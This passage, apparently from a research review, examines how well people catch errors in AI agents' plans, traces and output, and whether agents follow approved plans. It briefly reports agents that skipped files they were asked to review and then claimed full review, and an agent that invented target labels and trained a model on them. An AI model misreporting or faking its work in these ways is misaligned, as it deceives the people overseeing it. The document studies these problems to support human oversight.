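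Some of these errors are also matters of judgement. The council minutes contain hardly any follow-up tasks, so a careful reader might have decided that the plan didn't need the missing step. But the currency plan in the flight experiment could not have worked without another step.

Each kind of error appeared in only one task, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show which kind is hardest to notice. Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that it does.

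### Prompts that make people question a plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether people review plans more critically when they have to answer questions about them. They recruited 214 people online in July and August 2025 and gave each of them five writing tasks. For each task, participants pressed a button and received a plan and a finished draft, which the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained an error, which the draft repeated. The other two plans, one of which was for a short warm-up task, had no errors.

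Participants rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready, answered any questions, gave a second rating and wrote feedback for the AI. They couldn't edit the plan. What happened between the two ratings depended on their group:

- The control group (60 people) pressed a button to continue.
- The assumptions group (45 people) opened at least one step of the plan and said what assumption lay behind it. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
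- The what-if group (50 people) picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group (59 people) answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

The researchers then checked whether the written feedback mentioned the planted error. If it didn't, they counted this as overreliance, which means accepting incorrect AI output.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008, V = 0.19). V measures how strongly two things are related, from 0 to 1. With groups of this size, a V of 0.19 means the what-if group's rate of missed errors was at most 19 percentage points higher than the assumptions group's.

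But no group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that one prompt works better than the other, but not that either works better than no prompt. The what-if group also did worse than the control group, so part of the gap may be because the what-if prompt distracted people from the error. It asked them to choose the most critical step from a list, which could draw their attention to a sound step and didn't let them choose a missing one.

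Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless present the assumptions prompt as the most effective way to reduce overreliance, and say it did not increase mental effort. The claim about effort is better supported, since overall workload was similar in all four groups and participants found the assumptions questions less demanding than both prompts together.

People's opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. The group that answered both sets of questions rated them the most helpful but didn't miss significantly fewer errors than any other group.

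### Problems with the result

The p-value of 0.008 is probably too low. A V of 0.19 is consistent with a test that treated all 285 answers as independent, though they came from 95 people in the two groups, who gave three each. Someone who misses the error in one task may well read carelessly in the next, so one person's answers aren't independent. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.25 between them would raise the p-value above 0.05.

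Ghosh and colleagues also used a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between tasks. It covers accuracy on all five tasks, including whether people wrongly found fault with the two sound plans, so it doesn't test overreliance separately. Its published estimates contradict the simpler analysis:

| Group | Rank in the simpler analysis | Accuracy in the mixed model | Accuracy if the model's outcome is reversed |
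|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 (least accurate) | 58% | 42% |

Taken literally, the model's results mean that the assumptions prompt made people much less accurate than having no prompt, which would undermine the paper's main conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues report the low figure as an accuracy rate, but also describe the model as consistent with the simpler analysis.

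The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, so the percentages show how often people were wrong. Reversing them puts the groups in the same order as the simpler analysis. It would also resolve a second contradiction, that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors in the simpler analysis but more accurate on them in the model. The model also links open-minded thinking to lower accuracy, which would be surprising if the coding were correct. One weak result counts against this explanation, because reversing the outcome would mean that people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly less accurate.

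If the coding was backwards, the model supports the assumptions prompt more strongly than the simpler analysis does. With the prompt, the odds of a wrong judgement would be less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But Ghosh and colleagues also give a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison after correcting for the number of groups. That correction should have raised 0.002 to only about 0.01, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong. Without a corrected analysis, we can't tell from the model whether the prompt helps.

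The assumptions prompt may also have contained clues to some of the errors. When participants opened the flawed step in the plan for the app report, the suggested answers included that highlighting positives was "most important" for the team's confidence and that a balanced view would be more persuasive. In the council task, a suggested assumption behind the last step was that the mayor didn't need to know about action items, which the plan had left out. The what-if questions used a standard template with no such hints. People in the assumptions group might have found more errors because they read a clue, not because they thought harder about the plan. A real tool could offer similar clues only if it had already identified where an error was likely to be.

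Dropouts may also have biased the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size. Since 60 people finished in the control group and 45 in the assumptions group, at least about a quarter of the assumptions group must have left. If less careful people were more likely to leave, the group's results would look better than they should.

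### Reading a plan next to the finished draft

Even a solid result from this experiment would not apply directly to plan approval, because participants saw the draft as well as the plan. The draft of the app report praises the product at length and dismisses the complaints as minor. Anyone who compared it with the reviews could see the problem without looking at the plan.

Many people probably did concentrate on the draft. Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other participants think aloud while working through some of the same tasks. Four read the plan first, five focused mainly on the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. The prompts often led people to inspect steps they had skipped and return to the source material. These sessions suggest that showing people a plan doesn't ensure that they read it, which may be the most useful finding for designers of plan modes.

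It is unclear whether people would do better or worse with the plan alone. They would have much less to read, because the plans had only six steps while the longer drafts had more than 500 words. But a vague step such as "prioritize general usability improvements" looks harmless until the reader sees what the AI does with it.

### Explanations and revised plans

Another approach is to explain the plan to the user. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program, which was always right, and the rest came from GPT-4o, which was right half the time. GPT-4o presented its plans on their own, with an explanation, or with the chance to request a revision. Participants judged two plans of each type and could earn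 a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

Reviewers judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly when they saw only the plan, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because the plans spelled out every movement and showed where each ball had to end up, so a reader could trace the whole plan and compare the result with the goal. Most plans for everyday tasks give far less detail.

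With explanations, the share of correct judgements rose to 88% (p = 0.02). But the explanations included the answer. Before judging one plan, for example, participants read that it was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. They judged the unexplained plans before learning whether those plans were correct. Participants still judged incorrectly 12% of the time with explanations, which is more surprising than the improvement.

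Chen and colleagues also wrote the explanations themselves. An agent that didn't know its plan was wrong couldn't have provided them, and might have written a convincing defence of the error. The study therefore shows that a reliable check on the plan is useful, but it doesn't show that asking an agent to justify its plan would help.

When participants could request a revision, they chose one of two highlighted steps and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. They judged 69% of the revised plans correctly, compared with 76% of the unrevised ones. Their trust in the planner was 4.45 on a seven-point scale with revisions and 3.85 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study is at most weak evidence that revising plans makes people trust the planner more without making them better at judging its plans.

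Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revision has fixed the problem and then check the new version less carefully. This would be a serious weakness in plan modes where a language model redrafts the plan after each comment. But there is a simpler explanation for why participants trusted the revising planner more. They rated the ordinary planner after learning whether its plan had worked, and the revising planner after seeing only the new plan, so they may have trusted it more because they hadn't yet seen it fail.

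### What experts notice

People who know a field well should need less help to find errors in a plan. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants described their own data-science skills.

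One exercise comes closer to ordinary plan review than the writing experiment, because participants received a plan without any finished work and could edit it. The plan was for an analysis of which employees used Microsoft's Copilot and whether use was related to time spent on meetings and email. Participants had to judge whether the plan was good and then improve it without AI, for example by correcting the reasoning or adding, removing or reordering steps. In a second exercise, they criticised a finished analysis of the same question, also without AI. They had 30 minutes for both.

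Ma and colleagues combined the two exercises when reporting how many people caught each error. More than half of the participants caught most of the errors stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected to excluding employees who didn't use Copilot, which would have left nobody to compare the users with. Almost no one caught errors that required checking a claim against the evidence. None of the 20 participants pointed out that the finished analysis reported a correlation of -0.005, which is practically zero, but then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

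Ma and colleagues describe differences between participants by job rather than by expertise, and give no numbers, so their account doesn't show which changes experts made to the plan that novices didn't. Across the two exercises, designers asked why the analysis was needed and paid attention to the visuals. Product managers asked what the team would deliver and who would read it. Data scientists and software engineers went straight to the method.

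Expertise alone doesn't explain these differences. All five data scientists counted as experts, but the software engineers also focused on the method, and four of those five counted as novices. What people look for in a plan may depend as much on their job as on their skill. If so, a product manager and a data scientist reviewing the same plan might find more errors than two data scientists would.

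The study's main task gives more evidence about expertise. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, with the help of a coding agent. The data didn't record who had left, as noted in the brief. Without intervention, the agent tended to make up who had left based on measures such as working patterns, then use the same measures to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate or better, but it was only predicting data the agent had made up.

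Fifteen participants, six experts and nine novices, produced a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, four from experts and seven from novices, and none of the people who made them noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they were aware of the problem. Two novices missed it even though they had asked the agent to check its work or had agents criticise each other.

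Experts tended to work differently from novices. Four of the five people who began by exploring the data and breaking the task down were experts, while six of the nine who began by pasting the brief into the agent were novices. Experts also understood their finished work better, scoring 51% on average compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent, so expertise apparently helps only when people apply it to the task.

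Careful work also took time. Participants who understood their work well completed an average of 30% of the brief, compared with 76% for the others. Someone with a deadline may therefore have good reason to skim a plan, even if they could find its errors.

A plan for this task might not have exposed the flaw. Suppose one step is "estimate who is likely to leave from their working patterns" and a later one is "train a model to predict this from their working patterns." Each step sounds reasonable, and their order is sensible. The error is in how they connect, so a reader who checks them one at a time could approve both. This kind of error doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories used by Ghosh and colleagues, and it may be among the hardest to find.

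Participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate quality either. Those who were more willing to trust AI at the start were much more confident in their results (correlation of 0.68), but their results weren't measurably better. Ma and colleagues treat all of these findings as hypotheses for larger studies because they tested only 20 people from one company, who rated their own expertise.

### When nothing signals an error

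People are much better at finding errors when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Across the tasks, every participant received correct code, code with a hidden fault that passed the automated checks, and code with a fault that made the checks fail. The study examined finished code rather than plans.

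Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the hidden faults, even though they were highly confident in their judgement. Many ran checks that were too general to reveal the fault. For example, someone might run a program on an ordinary file and conclude that it works, when the fault affects only empty files. A log of their activity would show that they had tested the code, even though the test could not have found the fault. Other participants produced evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

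A plan usually resembles the code with a hidden fault, because the user can't run it and see it fail. Unless the agent or another program checks the plan, the user can find errors only by reading it. The detection rates for code may not apply to plans, since a short plan in plain language is easier to read than a program. But the study gives little reason to assume that a user who is confident in a plan has checked the part that matters.

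Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. One stopped checking the AI's work after deciding it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Plan review could follow the same pattern. A user who has approved ten good plans may only glance at the eleventh, and might not notice an error in it until the agent has acted.

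A plan mode could make some errors visible earlier by listing each requirement in the request next to the step that meets it. In the council example, "action items" would appear with no step beside it, so the reader wouldn't have to work out that a step was missing. The list would depend on how well the software extracted the requirements, and it couldn't include anything the user forgot to ask for. None of these studies tested such a list, but it would address omissions, which give readers the fewest clues that something is wrong.

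## Plans that are longer or harder to read than the actions

The writing experiment used plans of about six steps. Coding and data tools can produce much longer plans, and reading one may take more effort than looking at the finished work. A plan can also use terms its reader doesn't know, or be easy to read because it leaves out the risky part.

*BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for editing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The user writes a plan in YAML, a structured text format, and the software performs exactly the operations listed. Most of the plans in the paper's comparison with other tools have 15 to 65 lines. But when an algorithm has selected individual neurons to remove, the plan may need a separate operation for each one and can reach about 160,000 lines. No reviewer could usefully read a plan that long, and it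 would be better to check the rule that selected the neurons.

Another plan in the paper has 25 lines, compared with 54 for the same change in Python. It copies parts of a model into separate "experts" and sets up the gate that chooses between them. A machine-learning engineer could probably review it in a few minutes. The manager who asked for the new model couldn't judge it however long they spent, because they wouldn't understand its vocabulary.

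A plan can be easy to read but leave out something the reviewer needs to know. Suppose an agent proposes to "move the customer records to the new database format." If the new format has no field for a second phone number, the agent will delete those numbers, and a reviewer could approve the plan without learning that.

Making a plan easier to read can make it less precise or longer. For example, a technical plan might include the step "deduplicate on email address." Rewriting this as "remove duplicate customers" helps a reader who doesn't know the term, but hides that couples who share an email address will lose one of their two records. "Treat customers with the same email address as one person" is longer than either version, but it lets a non-technical reader see what might go wrong.

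### How much detail to include

More detail exposes more errors, but it also gives the reader more text in which to miss them. The number of errors caught is roughly:

errors caught = errors in the work × share the plan exposes × share of those the reader notices

The invented figures below show how a plan of medium length could work best.

| Plan | Errors exposed | Exposed errors noticed | All errors caught |
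|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 15 steps | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 60 steps | 90% | 30% | 27% |

The content of a plan's steps matters more than their number. A line such as "Confirm successful login" in the flight experiment takes time to read but rarely reveals a mistake. A line that names the table an agent will delete takes no longer to read and could prevent a serious loss. A plan can therefore give more detail for the steps that could do harm and less for the rest.

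### When the finished change is quicker to check

Suppose a coding agent plans a change that will contain five errors. The plan takes six minutes to read and shows three of them. The finished change takes three minutes to read and shows all five, because the other two arise only when the agent writes the code. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the reader notices every visible error.

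| What the user reads | Reading time | Errors exposed | Errors fixed in time if the change can be undone | Errors fixed in time if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 6 minutes | 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The finished change | 3 minutes | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the user can undo the change, reviewing the finished work is better than reading the plan, which takes twice as long and lets the user catch only three of the five errors. But if the agent's task is to email 10,000 customers, a user who reviews only the finished work will find all five errors after the emails have gone out. In that case it is better to read the plan, even though two errors will still reach the customers.

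Reading the plan first can also be the better choice when the work is reversible but expensive. Suppose each run costs $500 in computing time. A user who reads only the result finds all five errors and pays for a second run. A user who reads the plan first finds three of them before the first run. This saves $500 if those three are the errors that require a new run, such as using the wrong dataset, and the other two can be fixed by hand, such as a mislabelled chart. If either of the other two also requires a new run, the user still pays for it and has gained little from the six minutes.

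Sometimes the user can avoid the choice by having the agent work on a draft or a copy. The agent could write the emails without sending them, or change a test database instead of the real one. The user can then read the finished change before it takes effect. This doesn't reduce the cost of an expensive run, since the agent has to do the work before there is anything to read.

### The dispute over specification-driven development

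Software developers are already arguing about whether long plans are worth reading. In specification-driven development, a coding tool writes a detailed specification of the software, which the developer reviews before the agent writes any code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) is an influential critique of this approach. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three such tools in September 2025: Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's spec-kit and the Tessl Framework, which was still in private testing.

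Kiro writes three documents in turn, covering requirements, design and tasks. When Böckeler asked it to fix a small bug, the requirements document alone contained four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec-kit produced eight files for a single specification. She found that they repeated each other and the existing code, and wrote that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files". She used spec-kit for a modest feature that summarised data from an existing dashboard, and never finished the implementation. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance, and felt more in control, in the time it took to run spec-kit and review its output.

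Her experience with Tessl shows why specifications tend to grow. When she generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed, so she kept making the specification more precise. Each addition left the agent less to interpret but gave a reviewer more to read. She compares this to model-driven development, an older approach in which developers wrote formal models and software turned them into code. It never caught on for business applications, partly because the models took too much work. But the models' fixed structure let tools help authors write complete and consistent specifications, which is harder with ordinary prose.

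Böckeler often writes some form of specification before using a coding agent, and objects mainly to applying one elaborate process to tasks of every size. Her account is one developer's experience with early versions of the tools, and she points out that a proper evaluation would require people to use them on real projects for some time.

Defenders reply that writing code is no longer the hard part. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurer GEICO, argues that the bottleneck has moved to specification, review and verification. If so, that is a good reason to think carefully about what to build, but also to keep specifications short, because a tool that creates eight files to review makes the bottleneck worse.

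Kiro's *From chat to specs* emphasises that colleagues and stakeholders can read and edit the files before any code exists. This partly answers Böckeler's preference for reviewing code, because a product manager may not be able to review code. Defenders of spec-driven development also tend to have bigger projects in mind. In SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026), Brooker's examples from Amazon Web Services include drivers and cloud services, for which a few pages of requirements would not be excessive.

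GitHub Next's *Chopin*, which presents a prototype for planning in teams, defends planning most strongly. It claims that many senior developers no longer read code changes closely, because agents handle the details well, and that the plan determines whether a feature succeeds. But it also complains about length, describing 3,000-word plans that some tools ask the user only to accept or reject. At the average reading speed it cites, 238 words per minute, such a plan takes about 13 minutes to read.

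The two sides disagree most about whether reading a specification replaces reading the code or adds to it. Böckeler saw agents ignore parts of their instructions, and one recreated classes that its own notes said already existed. People who expect such errors have to check the code as well, so the specification is extra work for them, while those who trust the agent to implement it correctly can skip the code and may save time overall. Coding agents have improved since September 2025, which strengthens the defenders' case, but neither side offers measurements. Amazon and GitHub also make such tools and have an interest in their success.

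### What people find in long records of an agent's work

The closest evidence on plan length comes from studies of how people read traces, which are agents' records of their steps and actions. Unlike someone reviewing a plan, a person reading a trace can check a result, because the agent has already finished.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies using Magentic-UI. One seems to use the same sessions as the earlier hour-long study with the pizza order and the aquarium passes. Most participants found the agent's text and screenshots verbose or repetitive. Ten of the 12 completed answers to the aquarium question were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed.

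The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The requirements display listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was always available too.

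| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a concern for plan review because a plan mostly describes process. But each display came with its own three questions, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

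The final study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with a version that added requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant evidence, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the additions, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the additions and 271 without them, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the additions (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without them (3.6).

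The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a green tick. A plan that matched each requirement to a step could mislead people in the same way, because a listed step may not work. On the other hand, participants could use a web browser during the test, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden some of the benefit of the new display, which could be more useful to people with less time to check.

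*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems among people who use agents every day. Ten of the 12 people interviewed often watched the agent work, hoping to catch mistakes, but they mostly described its traces as illegible. Pu and colleagues also cite Fernandes and colleagues, who found that long reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they did.

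One proposed remedy is Sidecar, a side panel that picks out decisions the agent has made without asking. Sixteen people used an agent with and without it to prototype a web app or make a video. Sidecar helped them notice things they had failed to specify. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's work, so a shorter text doesn't necessarily take less effort to understand.

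These experiments probably overstate how much people read, because participants knew their job was to check the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything.

### How much a car assistant should report

People may like hearing about an agent's steps even if it doesn't help them catch errors. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are You Doing?* with 45 car company employees in a stationary mock-up of a car. Participants asked a voice assistant to plan routes that involved stops or looking up an address. One version said nothing until it finished. The other announced its planned steps and results about every five seconds, aloud and on a screen, then gave a short summary. Everyone used both versions, sometimes while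 doing a simulated lane-keeping task.

The assistant took the same total time with and without updates, 26 seconds for a three-step task and 45 seconds for a six-step one. But participants rated the longer task's speed 4.97 on a seven-point scale with updates and 3.62 without. Updates also improved their experience of the assistant, slightly increased their trust in it and slightly reduced the effort they reported. Effort fell mainly because participants were less frustrated.

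The comparison was mostly about when the assistant gave information. The silent version gave a longer answer at the end, and one participant said the same information was harder to absorb all at once. This suggests that a long plan might be easier to review in stages. But the assistant followed a script, and Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would notice a mistake. Trust rose even though both versions completed the same tasks equally well, so the increase isn't evidence that people became better at judging the assistant.

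In interviews after the test, participants said they wanted plenty of detail at first, then less as the assistant proved reliable, and more again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. For example, they worried more about emails and contacts than about the choice of a fast-food stop. Adjusting the detail this way would work well for plans if the software could recognise high-stakes requests. If it couldn't, the detail would disappear just as users became less inclined to look for errors. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their recommendations to tasks of up to about a minute, so the recommendations may not apply to agents that work for longer.

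### Reviewing a short plan or the equivalent code

The evaluation of the model-editing tool includes a rare direct comparison between a plan and code that does the same job. Barmina and colleagues gave reviewers a task description and either a YAML plan or a Python program, and asked whether the plan or program met the description. Half of the plans and programs contained one planted defect. The reviewers were all AI agents, running on three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Barmina and colleagues state that the experiment doesn't measure usability for people.

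The agents had a balanced accuracy of 94.2% on the plans and 95.0% on the code. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items they rejected and the share of correct items they accepted. The paired difference was one percentage point in favour of code (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points in favour of code to 0.7 in favour of plans). A second set of reviews of Python programs reached 95.3%.

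The agents rejected every defective item in both formats, so the test couldn't show whether either format makes defects easier to find. The whole difference between the formats came from false alarms, which work out to 21 on 180 correct plans and 18 on 180 correct programs. False alarms varied much more between tasks than between formats. Across all the reviews, the agents rejected 33 of 108 correct items for one kind of model merging and none of 108 for another task.

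When agents wrote their own solutions to these tasks, the plans were about half as long as the Python programs. The shorter length apparently did little to help AI reviewers, but it might help people more, because they tire and skim. These plans also differ from the ones most users see, because the software carries out each line exactly. Reviewing a YAML plan is in effect reviewing the action, whereas a step such as "update the customer records" leaves the agent to decide how to do it.

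### Remedies for long plans

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of steps, as the spreadsheet prototype did by allowing at most seven. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit against longer plans. It would stop a small bug fix from turning into pages of requirements, but an agent can meet it by combining several operations in one step. For example, "Clean the data and update the records" counts as one step and could hide a deletion.

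Summaries that open into detail are more promising, because they let readers choose how much to read. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted an overview with access to the details. *HANSEL* (2026) argues that existing tools for web agents treat checking as passive reading and should give people evidence they can interact with. But the interface with linked evidence barely improved accuracy. Readers have to suspect a step before they open it, and the most dangerous steps may look routine.

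Highlighting irreversible steps could help with this, because it shows people where to look before they suspect anything. A plan with 40 steps might contain only two that delete data or send messages, and a user with one minute could check those. None of these studies tested such highlighting, so the benefit is an inference. The warnings should preferably come from the software that controls the agent's tools, which can identify a "send email" function without relying on the agent's description. Warnings would be less reliable for shell commands and programs, which can do many things besides delete files. A missed warning could also make an irreversible step look safe.

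The evidence on diagrams is mixed. GitHub Next recommends them, arguing that people take in images faster than text, but reports no test of its prototype. In the Magentic-UI experiment, the flowchart had the lowest accuracy on wrong answers. Diagrams did better in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), in which 20 people experienced with coding agents answered questions about ten records of real coding sessions. They understood the sessions and located errors more accurately and quickly with diagrams than with ordinary logs. However, some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was one. Diagrams may be good for finding a known problem but less useful for noticing that a reasonable-looking process has gone wrong.

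Formal checks don't rely on a person to read the plan. A program compares the plan with rules written in advance, such as "never delete a table before backing it up." The plan must be in a format that software can interpret, and translating ordinary prose into that format could introduce errors. Barmina and colleagues tested their tool on 15 faults that arose before it saved anything, including malformed plans, references to missing parts of a model and failed checks. It detected all of them and left the original files unchanged. But a check could detect that a well-formed plan would edit the wrong model only if somebody had written a rule about which model to edit.

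A second AI model could read a long plan and point the user to likely errors. This looks promising because agents in the model-editing experiment rejected every defective item, but they had a precise task description, which users seldom write. They also rejected 56 of the 540 correct items, about 10%. Half the items in the experiment were defective. If only 5% of plans were flawed, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag all 50 flawed plans in every 1,000, along with about 99 sound ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false, and users might learn to ignore them.

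Other evidence on AI reviewers is less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. In another study, agents whose tools malfunctioned flagged an obvious error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A more basic difficulty, according to the paper, is that a reviewer often works from the same information as the agent it is checking. If neither model has seen the field for second phone numbers, both will probably approve the plan to move the customer records. Giving the reviewer direct access to the database would help it catch the omission more than having it reread the plan.

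### What an experiment with people would have to vary

No study seems to have given people the same plan at different lengths and measured how many errors they found. Such an experiment would need to keep the agent, the task and the planted errors the same while varying several things independently:

- **Length.** Some plans would include extra lines that reveal nothing about the errors, to separate the effect of length from that of useful detail.
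- **Risky detail.** The plan would either state the dangerous part, such as the deletion of phone numbers, or cover it with a general phrase.
- **Vocabulary.** Technical and plain versions would contain the same information, and both specialists and non-specialists would read them.
- **What people review.** Some would read the plan, some the finished change and some both.
- **Reversibility.** Some participants could correct the finished work, while others would lose part of their payment for every error that got through.

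Participants should decide how long to read, because the main problem with a long plan is that readers give up on it, and a fixed reading time would hide that. The researchers would also need to include some plans without errors, or a participant who rejected everything would look like an excellent reviewer. Besides errors caught and time spent, they could measure how well participants predict the agent's actions, since a long plan might improve those predictions without helping participants find more errors.

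The sample would have to be much larger than the groups of 12 to 20 in the studies of traces. Researchers would need about 170 independent judgements in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors people catch, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more to find out whether the best length differs between specialists and non-specialists, or between reversible and irreversible work.

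## Whether the agent follows the plan the user approved

Correcting a plan helps only if the agent follows the corrected version. In the flight experiment, about a third of the top-quality plans still ended in the wrong result. Studies of coding agents examine in more detail how agents' actions differ from their plans, but nearly all of these studies use plans that no user had approved.

### How the plan reaches the executor

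A language model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it has as input at that moment. The simplest way to give it a plan is to put the whole plan in the context, but nothing forces the model to follow it. After an hour of coding, a 200-word plan may be followed by tens of thousands of words of files, test results and error messages, and have less influence on the next action.

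A checklist keeps the plan more prominent, because the software can show it to the model again as the work proceeds. But the agent usually ticks off the items itself, so it can mark a step as done when it did the step badly or only partly.

The software can also send the executor one step at a time. This makes it harder to skip a step, but an executor that sees only the current step may lack the context to carry it out as the user intended. For example, if the user wrote "keep the old prices" in step 2, the executor might overwrite them in step 5.

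Vague steps weaken all of these arrangements, because an agent can follow "update the booking page" exactly and still surprise the user. The agent may also discover that a step is impossible or pointless. And a model may fall back on the usual way of working it learned in training, even when the plan specifies something else.

### Measuring adherence

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, open-source software that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. Most of the runs were attempts at one of 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it, and check the fix. This plan came from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Users neither saw nor edited it.

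The researchers labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that occurred at all.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any other kinds of phase that occurred.

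Overall adherence is the cube root of the coverage, order and fidelity scores multiplied together. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests scores 1, 1 and 0.8, or 0.93 overall. The second agent loses points for a sensible precaution, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

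The labels were reliable, as two of the researchers and the software agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions. But the labels record only the kind of work, so an agent that did the right kinds of work in the right order, but on the wrong file, would score 1. To check whether an agent followed a plan to change only the login page, a user would need a measure that also records which files the agent changed.

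### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues tested eight settings with four models: GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All are well behind today's best models.

| Plan in the system prompt | What the agents did | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard four phases | Devstral-small kept to the order but added other work; the other models often skipped reproducing the bug | Baseline for comparison |
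| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the standard workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly just found and fixed the code | Fewer for all four, with small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it, but less often than with no plan | Fewer for all four |
| Final check removed | Some agents still checked their fixes | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
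| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini ran them; DeepSeek-V3 struggled to fit them in | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, with a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added | Little else changed | About the same, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Fix placed before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often complied; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
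| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely; the others about as closely as before | More for all four |

The reordered plan is the most informative test for anyone who edits plans. When Devstral-small received periodic reminders of the standard plan, its order score was 0.99 on the tasks it solved. When the plan put the fix before reproduction, the score fell to 0.75, which is what an agent gets if it covers all four phases in the standard order. Its near-perfect adherence to the standard plan may therefore be weak evidence that it follows instructions, because that plan described what it would have done anyway.

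Repeating the plan is an easy remedy. Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan loses influence as the context grows, and the improvement with reminders fits this explanation. But adherence clearly rose for only one model, while success rose for all four, so the reminders may also have helped in other ways, such as stopping agents from exploring irrelevant folders.

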